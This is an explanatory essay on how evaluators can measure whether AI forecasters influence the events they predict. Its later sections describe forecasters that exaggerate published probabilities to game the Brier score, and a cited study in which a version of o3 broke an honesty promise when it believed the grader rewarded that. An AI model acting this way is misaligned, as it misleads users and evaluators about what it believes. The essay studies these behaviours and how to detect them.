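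**Researchers can ask users whether the forecast changed what they did**, but the wording matters a good deal. In *Information Treatments, Hypotheticals, and Event Studies*, Binder, Georgarakos and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of measuring how a Fed rate cut in September 2025 changed people's expectations. They asked about imagined decisions, gave randomly chosen people information about the real one, and compared answers from before and after the announcement. All three methods agreed on the direction of the effects, but the questions about imagined decisions produced substantially larger effects. The difference shrank when the researchers looked only at people for whom the real decision was news, and at people who knew about it by the second survey.

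An evaluator should ask investors about a particular forecast soon after they saw it, rather than ask what they would do if an AI gave a start-up an 80% chance. The first question should be what they already knew about the company. Investors may understate how much they copied, as professional forecasters might, and a manager who has just paid for an expensive subscription may overstate how useful it was. Where possible, the evaluator should check the answers against records, such as when a fund opened the forecast and when it committed money.

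The evaluator runs a second, similar AI on the same questions and keeps its forecasts sealed so that nobody can act on them. If both systems read the same news, the sealed forecasts show what a forecaster like the public one would predict from that news alone.

Comparing the two forecasters' accuracy doesn't work, because the public forecaster's influence changes the outcome for both. If they gave the same probability, they would get the same Brier score.

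The useful cases are those where the silent and public forecasters disagree. Suppose the market price and the analysts' average both start at 60% for a large group of start-ups, and the silent forecaster gives all of them 70%. The public forecaster gives half of them 80% and the other half 60%. A week later, the analysts' average is 66% for the first half and 64% for the second. Someone who looked only at the first half would see a 20-point surprise followed by a six-point rise, and might conclude that analysts move 0.3 points for each point of surprise. But the analysts' average also rose four points for the second half, where the public forecast repeated the market price. The 20-point difference between the public forecasts therefore corresponds to a difference of only two points between the analysts' averages, or 0.1 points per point of surprise.

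Even the 0.1 could be too high if the public forecaster does better research. It may disagree with the silent one because it found a fact that the analysts later found on their own. A second run of the same system with the same documents is a better silent forecaster than a rival product, since the two runs differ mostly by chance. If the company also chooses at random which run to publish, the direction of the disagreement can't depend on the news.

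## Estimate influence from past records

Many evaluators have only an archive of past forecasts and outcomes, with no lottery or market price to work with. Such archives are inexpensive and can be very large, but the records often fit pure influence as well as they fit pure foresight, and collecting more of the same records doesn't help distinguish the two.

### Why foresight and influence fit the same record

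Suppose a forecaster rates each start-up's strength, x, from public facts on a scale from 0 to 1. It always publishes x as the chance that the company's funding round will close, so its forecast is f(x) = x. The archive shows that it is perfectly calibrated. Of the companies with x = 0.6, 60% close their rounds, and the same holds all along the scale. Now write the average outcome as

Y = g(x) + α × forecast,

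where g(x) is the effect of the company's own strength and α is how much each extra point of forecast adds to its chance of success. Because the forecast always equals x, any α between 0 and 1 fits the archive, as long as g(x) = (1 − α)x.

| α | g(x) | Chance of success at x = 0.6, forecast 60% | Chance of success at x = 0.6, forecast 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure foresight) | x | 60% | 60% |
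| 0.5 | 0.5x | 60% | 70% |
| 1 (pure influence) | 0 | 60% | 80% |

The three explanations make the same predictions for every case in the archive and differ only on what would happen if the forecaster published 80% for a company with x = 0.6, which it never did.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that when the forecast is a fixed function of the facts, records can't establish its influence without further assumptions. They took census data on incomes, added an effect of forecasts whose size they knew, and trained a second model to predict outcomes from the facts and the forecast together. Even with 200,000 records, the second model attributed the outcomes entirely to the forecast. When the researchers switched to a different forecaster, this model predicted worse than one trained without the forecasts. Statistical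 software may still produce an estimate of α from such records, but it would be meaningless.

Sorting the archive into high and low forecasts and comparing their outcomes doesn't help either. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) points out that the outcomes may differ only because the forecaster can tell strong cases from weak ones.

### When records can reveal influence

To separate the forecast's effect from that of the facts, the evaluator needs cases in which the forecast changed but the facts didn't, or an assumption that replaces them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations where this is possible.

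The simplest case is randomness in the forecasts. If similar companies sometimes got 76% and sometimes 84% by chance, the evaluator can compare their outcomes. The comparison covers only forecasts the system might have given those companies, so the evaluator can't learn from it what a forecast of 20% would have done. In the census experiment, the researchers added random noise to the forecasts, and the second model then predicted outcomes under a new forecaster as accurately as a model trained on that forecaster's own data. A little noise was enough, though the experiment again used 200,000 records.

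AI forecasters built on language models already have some of this randomness, since two runs on the same question can give different numbers. But one run may give a higher number because its search happened to find good news about the company, and that news also bears on the outcome. To avoid this problem, the evaluator can rerun the model several times on the documents from the published run and use only the gap between the published number and the average of the reruns. If that gap has a standard deviation of four points and forecasts are as influential as in the funding example, the evaluator needs about 6,700 forecasts to detect the influence.

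The effect can also show up if the forecasting model is more complex than the true relation between facts and outcomes. Suppose that, without forecasts, success would rise in a straight line with x, but the forecaster publishes x². At x = 0.5 it publishes 25%, which is 25 points below a straight line from 0% to 100%. Suppose also that average success is 0% at x = 0, 40% at x = 0.5 and 100% at x = 1, so at the midpoint it is 10 points below the same line. The company's strength can't have caused that bend, so the forecast must have, and α is 10/25 = 0.4.

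This works only if the true relation is linear, or at least simpler than the forecasting model, and the forecast's effect adds to the effect of the facts. In one experiment, the true relation was a small neural network with three hidden units, and the method started to work once the forecaster's network was larger than that. The researchers knew how complex the relation was because they had built it, but an evaluator usually doesn't know, and a good forecaster's predictions will be nonlinear mostly because the true relation is. For AI forecasters, this is the least convincing of the three approaches.

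Forecasts issued in discrete steps are more promising. If a company rounds its forecasts to the nearest ten points, a start-up with a calculated chance of 74.9% appears as 70% and one with 75.1% appears as 80%. The two are almost equally strong, but investors see numbers ten points apart. If start-ups just below 75% close their funding rounds 64% of the time and those just above do so 68% of the time, the slope is again 0.4. The method assumes that everything else affecting whether rounds close changes smoothly around 75%. In the census experiment, rounding the forecasts worked as well as adding noise.

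All three results assume that forecasts change outcomes but not the facts that go into later forecasts, and that a forecast about one company doesn't affect another. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues discuss both limits. They created the forecasts' effects themselves, so their experiments show that the methods work when these assumptions hold, but not how often the assumptions hold in practice.

Later work has mostly dealt with models that their owners keep retraining. For example, a lender's model affects who gets cheap loans, which affects who repays and therefore the data for the next model. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, worked out the first confidence intervals for this process. Their method doesn't rely on passive records alone, because the operator must also try slightly altered versions of the policy, such as different prices in different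 local markets. Gao, Wen and colleagues (November 2026), in a paper with the same title, extended the method and showed that intervals can be much too narrow if they ignore errors carried over from earlier rounds. Both papers measure uncertainty about the model that retraining produces, not about the effect of a particular forecast.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) studies how well records of an app's existing users apply to everyone who might use it, when both groups react to its predictions. In the paper's worst case, the existing users fulfil the predictions and the wider population does the opposite. Records that cover only a forecaster's current customers could mislead an evaluator in the same way.

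### Comparing cases around a threshold

The same idea works when a forecast triggers an action. Suppose an archive contains these invented results for the fund whose program joins every round with a forecast of at least 75%.

| Forecast | Rounds that closed |
|---|---|
| 71–73% | 60% |
| 73–75% | 62% |
| 75–77% | 72% |
| 77–79% | 74% |

The success rate jumps by ten points between the two middle groups, but some of that jump comes from ordinary foresight, because companies with higher forecasts tend to be stronger. On each side of the threshold, the success rate rises by one point for each point of forecast. Extending the two trends to a forecast of exactly 75% gives a success rate of 63% from below and 71% from above, so the fund's rule adds eight points. Economists call this method a *regression discontinuity* design.

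If the fund joined only 80% of the rounds above the threshold and none below it, the effect of its joining is 8 / 0.8 = 10 points. That calculation needs a record of which rounds the fund joined, as well as its rule.

The evaluator should also count the cases on each side of the threshold. An unusual number of forecasts at 75% or 76%, and few at 74%, suggests that somebody raised the forecasts for favoured companies. Those companies may differ from the ones just below the threshold in ways that affect success. If another fund or a bank uses the same threshold, the jump combines the effects of all their actions.

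Few archives have enough cases close to a threshold, and the evaluator can't add more as they could in an experiment. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 63% to 71%, the evaluator needs about 540 cases on each side, and more after allowing for the sloping lines. Gower-Winter and Krempl give a formula for the minimum number of cases, meant for randomly assigned predictions. It would put the minimum at about 265 on each side, but a sample that small would detect the rise only about half the time. They use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the available cases.

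The eight points also apply only to companies with forecasts near 75%. Joining a round might make no difference to a company with a 95% chance, or to one with no chance. Investors who read the forecasts will hardly distinguish 74% from 76%, so the comparison misses most of the influence that the forecasts have through investors' beliefs. If there is no jump, the evaluator can conclude that the rule has little effect near the threshold, but not that the forecasts have no influence.

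### Errors and outages

Sometimes a mistake changes a published number but not the event it describes. *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (Beaudry and Willems, 2018) describes research on "false announcements" about the American economy, in which officials first publish a figure of, say, 100 for national output and later revise it to 99. Several studies have found that economic activity rises after such overestimates. If the extra point was purely a measurement error, people must have responded to the number itself. This inference could fail because measurement errors may be larger when the economy is changing quickly, and those changes would also affect later activity.

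Faults in an AI forecaster can also help an evaluator estimate its influence. A software fault might add ten points to every forecast for an afternoon, or a broken connection might stop the company from publishing for three days. The evaluator then compares the outcomes of the affected questions with those of similar questions from just before and after. The cause of the fault has to be unrelated to the outcomes. A routine server failure probably qualifies, but a crash caused by thousands of frightened depositors checking on their bank doesn't, because their fear could also make the bank fail.

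An outage usually affects too few questions to give a precise answer. If it stopped the release of 30 forecasts in the funding example, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would be about plus or minus 18 percentage points, even with thousands of ordinary cases for comparison. Other events that week could also affect all 30 outcomes. Evaluators can combine many outages if the operator has kept a record of them.

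### Forecasters assigned by chance

Beaudry and Willems used differences in optimism between staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to estimate the influence of its forecasts. The IMF forecasts growth for all its member countries (then 189). A "mission chief" leads the team for each country, and the IMF regularly moves chiefs to new countries. Some chiefs are habitually more optimistic than others. If chance largely determines which countries get the optimists, some countries receive higher growth forecasts for reasons unrelated to their economies.

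The study had four steps.

1. Identify the mission chief for each country and year, using travel records and staff reports. This worked for about 80% of cases since 1990 and produced 705 names, of whom 475 had led teams for more than one country.
2. Estimate each chief's optimism from errors in one-year growth forecasts, after allowing for differences between countries and years. For any given country, use only the chief's record in other countries, so that the country's own history can't affect the measure.
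3. Check that optimism travels with the chief. For each point by which a chief's forecasts elsewhere were too high, the average three-year forecast for the new country was about 0.1 points too high.
4. Use the chief's optimism as an instrument for the forecast error, and estimate the effect on recessions.

Overestimating average growth by one percentage point over three years raised the chance of a recession in the third year by 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 28). That is a large effect, because the average chance was only about 25%, but the estimate is imprecise.

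A second version, which also used the team's one-year forecast error as an instrument, gave about 8 points. But that error depends on what happened in the first year as well as on the team's mood. A banking crisis that year would make the forecast look too optimistic and could also cause a later recession. Beaudry and Willems reply that most recessions arrive suddenly. The two instruments failed a statistical test of their validity at the 5% level in one of four versions.

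The method also assumes that a chief's optimism affects the economy only through the forecast. This is debatable, because mission chiefs also advise governments, and an optimist might recommend looser budgets. Beaudry and Willems found no significant effect in advanced economies, where there are many other forecasts, and they take this as support for their assumption. But advanced economies also rely less on the IMF's advice and loans, so the result would be the same if the advice caused the harm.

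They think debt is the mechanism. Governments, companies and households borrow against growth they expect, and struggle to repay when it doesn't arrive. *The downside of great expectations* (2022), the American Economic Association's summary of the version published that year, reports that a one-point overestimate lowers growth three years later by about one point. It adds that in follow-up research by Willems and Ramzy Al-Amine, excessive caution had only a small positive effect.

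The timing matters for evaluators. In a separate analysis, Beaudry and Willems found that higher growth forecasts were followed by faster growth for two years and by slower growth from the fourth year on. Someone who checked after two years might call the forecasts self-fulfilling, and someone who checked later might call them self-defeating. (The early rise may be partly foresight, because this analysis didn't separate justified optimism from unjustified.)

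Different versions of an AI forecaster can serve the same purpose as the mission chiefs. Suppose a company's servers send each question to whichever of two versions is free. One version gives start-ups an average chance of 78%, and the other gives 72%. In the funding example, their rounds would close 67.2% and 64.8% of the time. Dividing this 2.4-point gap by the 6-point gap in forecasts gives the slope of 0.4. Detecting such a small gap in outcomes would take about 6,100 questions per version. The comparison fails if the company sends harder questions to the better model, or if it replaced one version with the other in March and the market for start-ups changed at about the same time. If the versions also write different explanations, the gap includes the effect of those explanations.

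### Why people follow a forecaster

An archive can also show whether people copy a forecaster, and whether they do so because it is accurate. Hubert (2011), in *Do Central Bank Forecasts Influence Private Agents?*, used data from 1999 to 2007 to study the central banks of Sweden, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Switzerland, which publish their forecasts promptly. For each country, Hubert estimated how private forecasters' latest inflation forecast depended on the central bank's previous forecast, their own previous forecast, and the surprise in the latest inflation figure.

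In Sweden, private forecasters gave a weight of 0.67 to the central bank's previous forecast and 0.39 to their own when forecasting at the shortest horizon. The weight on the central bank's forecast was 0.94 in the United Kingdom and 0.79 in Japan. Hubert found no reliable influence in Canada or Switzerland, and no sign that the central banks copied the private forecasters.

Hubert compared the accuracy of the central banks' and private forecasters' inflation forecasts to find out why the private forecasters followed the banks. Only Sweden's central bank had been more accurate than the private forecasters. At the two shortest horizons, they followed it only when its recent forecasts had been better than their own. The British and Japanese banks had no such advantage, so Hubert attributed their influence to *signals*, meaning hints about future policy or about information only the bank had.

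The published version from 2015, *Do Central Bank forecasts influence private agents?*, instead found influence in all five countries and no link between that influence and accuracy, even in Sweden. The change suggests that such results are sensitive to the choice of data and method.

Shared public news could also explain some of the apparent influence, because Hubert's measure of news covers only the latest surprise in the figure everyone was forecasting.

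An evaluator could run the same test on an AI forecaster and a panel of analysts. If the analysts give the AI more weight after a run of good forecasts, they are probably following it for its accuracy. If its recent record makes no difference, they may be following it because they expect others to, or they may not be checking its record. The test measures the AI's influence on the analysts' beliefs, not on outcomes.

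### What backtests show

In a *backtest*, the evaluator asks a current AI forecaster about past events and gives it only documents from before each event. A forecast made in December can't influence an event from the previous June, so backtests are an easy way to get forecasts that, like sealed ones, can't affect the outcome. But backtests have two weaknesses, and both can hide influence.

The model may already know the answers, because its training text may report how the events turned out. Suppose forecaster A, whose true sealed Brier score is 0.280, remembers the outcome of one question in five and gets those exactly right. Its backtest score improves to 0.224. Subtracting this from its released score of 0.232 gives a steering term of +0.008 instead of the true −0.048, so A's influence no longer shows in the results.

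An earlier forecast may also have influenced the event. Suppose an older version of A published a forecast of 80% for the same start-ups at the time, and 68% of them closed their rounds. If today's version also forecasts 80%, its backtest score will be 0.232, the same as its released score, and the steering term will be zero. The new forecast had no influence on those rounds, but the old forecast's influence improved its backtest score.

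Avoiding both problems at once is hard. The model is less likely to answer from memory on questions resolved after its training data ends than on older ones, but somebody is more likely to have published an AI forecast about them. Questions whose outcomes are settled but unpublished largely avoid both problems, but they are scarce.

Evaluators can at least check whether the model remembers the outcomes. They can compare its accuracy on events just before and just after its training data ends, since a sudden drop suggests that it had been remembering answers. They can also ask the questions without supplying any documents. If the forecaster normally searches the web, it should search a frozen archive during the test, because a live page with an old date may contain later edits.

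### The log an operator must keep

Most of these methods require a proper record of the forecasts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that benchmark datasets rarely include the predictions people had received when the data were collected. The operator of an AI forecaster should record five things for every question.

| Record | Details | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The published number, the unrounded number and any unpublished runs | Comparing cases that differ only by rounding or chance |
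| Version | The model, prompt, scaffold and documents, and how the company chose the version | Comparing versions and rerunning old forecasts |
| Time | When the system made the forecast, when each group could first see it, and any outages | Separating the forecast from other news and using faults as experiments |
| Audience | Who could see the forecast and who opened it | Estimating how far it spread |
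| Action | What users did, and any rule that tied an action to the number | Measuring the effect of thresholds and tracing the route to the outcome |

Operators are most likely to neglect the last of these. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a dropout risk score for each pupil in grades 6 to 9. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department believed that the scores could lead to help that kept pupils in school, but nobody systematically recorded what help schools gave in response. When a pupil with a high score graduated, the scores and outcomes alone can't show whether the score was a false alarm or help kept the pupil in school.

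A record of actions also lets the evaluator check whether a known route explains all of a forecast's influence. If it does, the forecast should make no difference once the action is known, as in the conditional forecasts of Boeken and colleagues. Suppose investors say they ignore the forecasts and only the fund's automatic rule matters. Otherwise similar companies that the fund joined should then be equally likely to succeed whether the published forecast was 76% or 84%. If they aren't, either the forecast affects the outcome by another route or the companies differ in some way that the log doesn't record.

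Much of this information belongs to customers, and a hedge fund won't want to reveal its trades. The operator can ask for it in the contract, with a delay of several months so that the trades are no longer sensitive. The operator should also prevent later edits to the log and include the forecasts it decided not to publish, because the published ones alone would be a selected sample.

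## Test whether the forecaster picks forecasts for their effects

A release experiment can show that publishing forecaster A's 80% forecast raises a start-up's chance of closing its funding round from 60% to 68%, but not why A chose 80%. A may be overconfident, may overestimate its own influence, or may have chosen 80% because that forecast scores well once investors have reacted to it. Only the third is selection for effect. More skill would correct the first two errors but could make selection for effect worse.

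### Why the Brier score rewards exaggeration

Suppose that releasing a forecast p gives the event a probability of a + bp, where b is the slope of the response function. Putting this into the formula for the expected Brier score gives

p² + (a + bp)(1 − 2p) = a + (b − 2a)p + (1 − 2b)p².

For the funding rounds, a = 0.36 and b = 0.4, so the expected score is

0.36 − 0.32p + 0.2p².

This is a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at p = 0.32 / (2 × 0.2) = 0.8. A therefore gets the best expected score by publishing 80%, even though only 68% of the rounds then close. The honest forecast is the fixed point, 60%, which scores slightly worse (0.240 against 0.232).

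The reason is that the Brier score squares the gap between forecast and probability. Moving a little above 60% therefore costs almost nothing in accuracy at first, while every extra point makes success likelier and the outcome easier to predict. The two effects balance when

forecast − resulting probability = b × (forecast − 50%).

For A, that is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points, the gap between 80% and 68%.

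If b is above 0.5, 1 − 2b is negative and the curve opens downward. Its lowest point is then at one end, so the best forecast is either 0% or 100%. A forecast of 0% has an expected score of a, and a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 1 − a − b. This is why 100% beat the honest 80% in the bank example, where b is 0.75.

The honest forecast is 60% in every row of this table.

| Slope b | Best-scoring forecast | Frequency that follows | Overconfidence |
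|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 60% | 1 point |
| 0.2 | 63% | 61% | 3 points |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| 0.75 | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| 0.9 | 100% | 96% | 4 points |

A sign that a forecaster picks forecasts for their effects is that its released forecasts are more extreme than the frequencies that follow them. This sign is imperfect because the exaggeration is too small to notice with a slope of 0.1. The overconfidence also shrinks when the influence is greatest, because with a slope of 0.9 the forecast nearly makes itself true.

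Ordinary overconfidence also makes forecasts too extreme, so the evaluator should compare the forecasts the forecaster gives for release with those it expects to stay sealed. If the forecaster is simply overconfident, both sets will be too extreme. If only the released forecasts are too extreme, the evaluator has a reason to investigate further.

### How general the problem is

Other scoring rules have the same flaw. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any strictly proper scoring rule, some response functions have a single fixed point but give a better score to another forecast. If the response function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth ones, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the range.

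They also limit how large the error can be. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring forecast misses the resulting probability by at most the steepest slope times the forecast's distance from 50%. With a slope of 0.4, the error can't exceed 20 points. A's 12-point error is exactly the limit for a forecast of 80%.

To estimate the typical error, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated events with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear response functions. The average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities that followed was 0.100, which is about the distance produced by a forecast seven percentage points too high on one outcome and seven too low on another. In a quarter of the cases, the distance was above 0.138. Because the response functions were random, these results show that large errors are easy to produce, but they don't measure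 how strongly people respond to real AI forecasts.

One of their examples is a newspaper's AI that predicts a bank run. The response function has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%, so the AI could truthfully publish any of them. But under their formula, a forecast of 100% scores best, with an expected score of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10% or 90% (lower is better). Publishing it raises the chance of a run to about 95%.

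Even a forecaster that published only fixed points would have to choose between 10% and 90%, and the choice would largely decide whether the bank survived. Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that this choice is the real danger, because people consult a forecaster in order to be influenced by it. Heitzig proposes that the forecaster instead report a range determined by a rule set in advance. Under mild conditions, the range runs from the probability with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach. For the bank, that is 20% to 80%. This leaves the forecaster no choice, but a depositor would learn very little from so wide a range. Evaluators would also find it hard to score, since proper scoring rules don't work well for ranges.

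For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that an evaluator who knows a limit on the slope can design a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the evaluator likes. Such a rule makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others, which they compare to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model where users can audit the forecaster.

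### When a forecaster would act on the incentive

Developers train most AI forecasters in a way that doesn't reward them for steering events. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes forecasting agents trained with the Brier score on questions that had already resolved. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes similar training, but adds a reward for accuracy to the Brier score on questions that aren't yes-or-no. A forecast about a funding round that closed last year can't affect it, so in this kind of training the best forecast is the true probability.

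Training on events that haven't happened yet, however, can reward a model for influencing them. In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model makes forecasts at 8 p.m., the system looks up the outcomes the following evening, and the model learns from its scores. One sample question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. A forecast can't change the temperature, so a model trained on such questions learns little about steering events. But if a company trained a model this way on forecasts it had already sold to investors, the model's reward would include any improvement in its score that came from influencing those investors.

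Even then, the result depends on how the model learns. Suppose the company repeatedly corrects the forecast towards the frequency it has just observed. A starts by forecasting 80%, and 68% of rounds close. Its forecast moves to 68%, and 63% close. It then moves to 63%, and 61% close, and so on until the forecast reaches 60%. As Treutlein and Hudson explain in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, each correction treats the outcomes as given, so training never rewards the model for changing them. But if the model tries 60% on some start-ups and 80% on others, and training reinforces whichever forecast scored better, it will drift towards 80%.

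That drift could be very slow, because the two scores differ by only 0.008 and individual Brier scores vary a lot. An evaluator would need about 10,800 forecasts at each level to detect the difference reliably, and the same noise affects a learning system. For the bank, where raising the forecast from 80% to 100% improves the score from 0.16 to 0.05, about 70 forecasts at each level would be enough. Training is therefore most likely to produce steering on the questions where steering does the most damage, provided there are enough of them.

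A forecaster can also end up steering events without being trained on its own influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this could happen. Developers might keep whichever version of a model scored best, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiment, or customers might buy from whoever tops the public leaderboard. The model might also search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. A model trained only on past events might generalise in an unexpected way once it knows that people will read its answers.

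Rubi and Johannes, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on scoring rules, discuss this last possibility in a post on the Alignment Forum. On historical data, a forecaster that ignores its own influence and one that exploits it make identical forecasts, because neither can affect past events, so training on that data can't favour either one. Rubi and Johannes think a forecaster that ignores all its effects would be safest, but they don't expect one to arise by default and don't know how to make it more likely.

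None of these works reports a deployed forecaster that chooses forecasts for their effects. For most systems trained on old questions, I expect odd forecasts to be honest mistakes more often than forecasts chosen for their effects. But the training method alone isn't enough to tell which they are, and a direct test takes fairly little effort.

### Ask the same question for different audiences

The test is to ask for the same forecast several times and change only who will see it. It works best on questions where the sealed forecast and the fixed point differ. For example, the overlooked start-ups have a 50% chance if nobody releases a forecast and 60% if someone publishes a forecast of 60%.

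1. Describe the forecast as sealed, as visible to one small investor, or as published to every investor in the market. Keep everything else in the prompt the same, including the documents.
2. Ask each version in a fresh session, many times over. If answers vary from run to run with a standard deviation of five points, detecting a three-point shift takes about 44 runs per version.
3. In separate sessions, ask what would happen if an identical forecaster published 40%, 60% or 80%.
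4. Repeat all of this on questions that no forecast can affect, such as last quarter's unpublished revenue.
5. Compare the shifts with the response function estimated from a release experiment.

Here is what three kinds of forecaster would answer.

| Stated audience | Ignores its influence | Anticipates its influence | Selects for effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (sealed) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One small investor | 50% | 50% | 50% |
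| Every investor | 50% | 60% | 80% |

A shift from 50% to 60% is honest anticipation. A shift to 80% goes beyond the fixed point and suggests selection for effect.

The separate question about an identical forecaster helps rule out an honest mistake. If the model expects publishing 80% to produce an 80% chance of success, it has overestimated its influence but is reporting what it believes. If it expects a 68% chance and publishes 80% anyway, it is publishing a number it doesn't believe.

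The evaluator also needs start-ups with poor prospects. If the slope is still 0.4 but the fixed point is 40%, the best-scoring forecast is 20%. A forecaster that picks forecasts to get a good Brier score will therefore go below the fixed point for weak companies and above it for strong ones. A forecaster that is more optimistic because it expects an audience will raise its forecasts for both. So will one that favours its owner's investments, which also picks forecasts for their effects, but for a different purpose. A shift on questions that no forecast can affect suggests a general reaction to the wording.

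The fixed point is only an estimate. If a release experiment shows that 68% of rounds close after a forecast of 80%, and the slope could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the fixed point lies between 56% and 63%. A published forecast of 80% is clearly beyond it, but a forecast of 64% would be too close to be sure. When there are several fixed points, as in the newspaper example, a forecaster can pick forecasts for their effects without going beyond any of them. The evaluator should check whether it consistently forecasts the one that is easiest to predict.

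*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a related test for that tendency. The evaluator tells a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A model that selects for predictability should lean towards simple experiments.

### Change what the model believes about its score

A capable model may detect that a prompt about audiences is a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI of whether models do what they think will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. When the researchers put a grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated it as a trap. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

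They therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a world in which the grader rewards one behavior and the model's developers or users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same task. A model that follows its grader will behave differently in the two cases, and the direction of the difference distinguishes it from a model that follows its developers or users.

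In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version from the same run broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

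The reversal matters because changing models' beliefs about only one party had failed earlier. The models assumed that the other parties wanted the same thing, so the results didn't show whom the models were trying to please. With opposed preferences, the method correctly identified whom models were trying to please when the researchers had deliberately trained them to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership.

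An evaluator could adapt this to forecasting. One copy of the model learns that its grader applies the ordinary Brier score to published forecasts, while customers want published numbers to match what then happens. The other copy learns the reverse. On the funding question, a model that follows its grader should publish 80% in the first case and 60% in the second, while an honest one should publish 60% in both. For sealed forecasts, the same number is best under both standards, so any difference must come from something else in the documents.

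Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because a model that picks forecasts to get a good score might fail to work out that 80% gets one. The method also needs access to the model's training, which an outside evaluator won't have without the company's help. Højmark and colleagues tested coding and honesty, and caution that their results apply only to the kinds of task they tried.

Reading the model's reasoning is easier. A sentence such as "publishing a higher number will improve my score" would be strong evidence that the model picks forecasts for their effects, but the absence of such a sentence proves little, because a model may not write down everything it takes into account. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor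 the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

### Can models predict how people will react?

To choose 80% deliberately, a forecaster has to know roughly how investors will respond to it. There is little evidence on whether language models can do this. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) looked for studies that chose an action, had a model predict how a real person would respond to it, and scored the prediction. Of 113 works, only two did this in their main evaluation, and neither used a language model. They then checked every experiment in the 25 works on language models, and none met the criteria. They point out that this is a gap in testing and that the models may well have the ability.

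Their proposed experiment uses negotiations, but it would also work for forecasts. The model first predicts how likely each investor is to join if shown a forecast of 60% and if shown one of 80%. The evaluator then shows each investor one of the two, chosen at random. The model's predictions should beat those of a similar model that isn't told which forecast the investor will see, and those of a simple baseline that uses only the average response to each forecast. A model that fails both comparisons probably can't plan its influence on individual investors.

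A forecaster that can't predict people's reactions could still pick forecasts for their effects. It can learn by trial and error that forecasting 80% scores well, without any model of investors. Customers can also favor forecasters that say 80% by choosing the one with the best record. Being able to predict reactions doesn't guarantee that a forecaster can steer them. In one of the two studies that passed Jiang and Wang's test, a tutoring system got better at predicting learners while the teaching policy chosen with it got worse.

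### Score only the sealed forecasts

If a forecaster can improve its score by influencing events, one remedy is to score only forecasts that nobody sees before the outcome is known. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, where an "oracle" is an AI that can only answer questions. The system hides a small, randomly chosen share of the answers from everyone and scores them automatically once the outcome is known. All other answers earn zero reward, whatever happens. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is why the paper calls it a *counterfactual oracle*.

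The test used 26 fictional companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, each company earned a fixed profit. If investors saw it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. The oracle learned to predict the hidden case almost perfectly, but its errors on published predictions never disappeared. For a company that would earn 6 if the prediction stayed hidden, it published 6, and the company then earned 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been correct, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

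The same thing happens with the overlooked start-ups. A forecaster scored only on sealed forecasts will publish 50%, and 56% of the rounds will close. It has no reason to exaggerate, but its published numbers are six points too low. Heitzig objects to counterfactual oracles because their answers describe what would happen if no one read them, which no longer applies once someone does.

People often want a warning to describe what would happen if nobody acted on it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when we ask about future risks, we hope the prediction will prompt action that makes it false. For example, a regulator would rather hear that a bank has a 70% chance of failing if nobody acts than hear a lower figure that assumes a rescue.

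Sealing forecasts also leaves less training data, because the model can learn only from the sealed cases. A company that seals one forecast in ten has to discard nine-tenths of its outcomes for training. The method fails if a sealed answer gets out by another route. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after sealing the first one's answer, since the first might then predict a world in which people have read the second's answer. Rubi and Johannes add that two companies' oracles could each take the other's public forecast into account and together reach a self-fulfilling answer that neither would have given alone.

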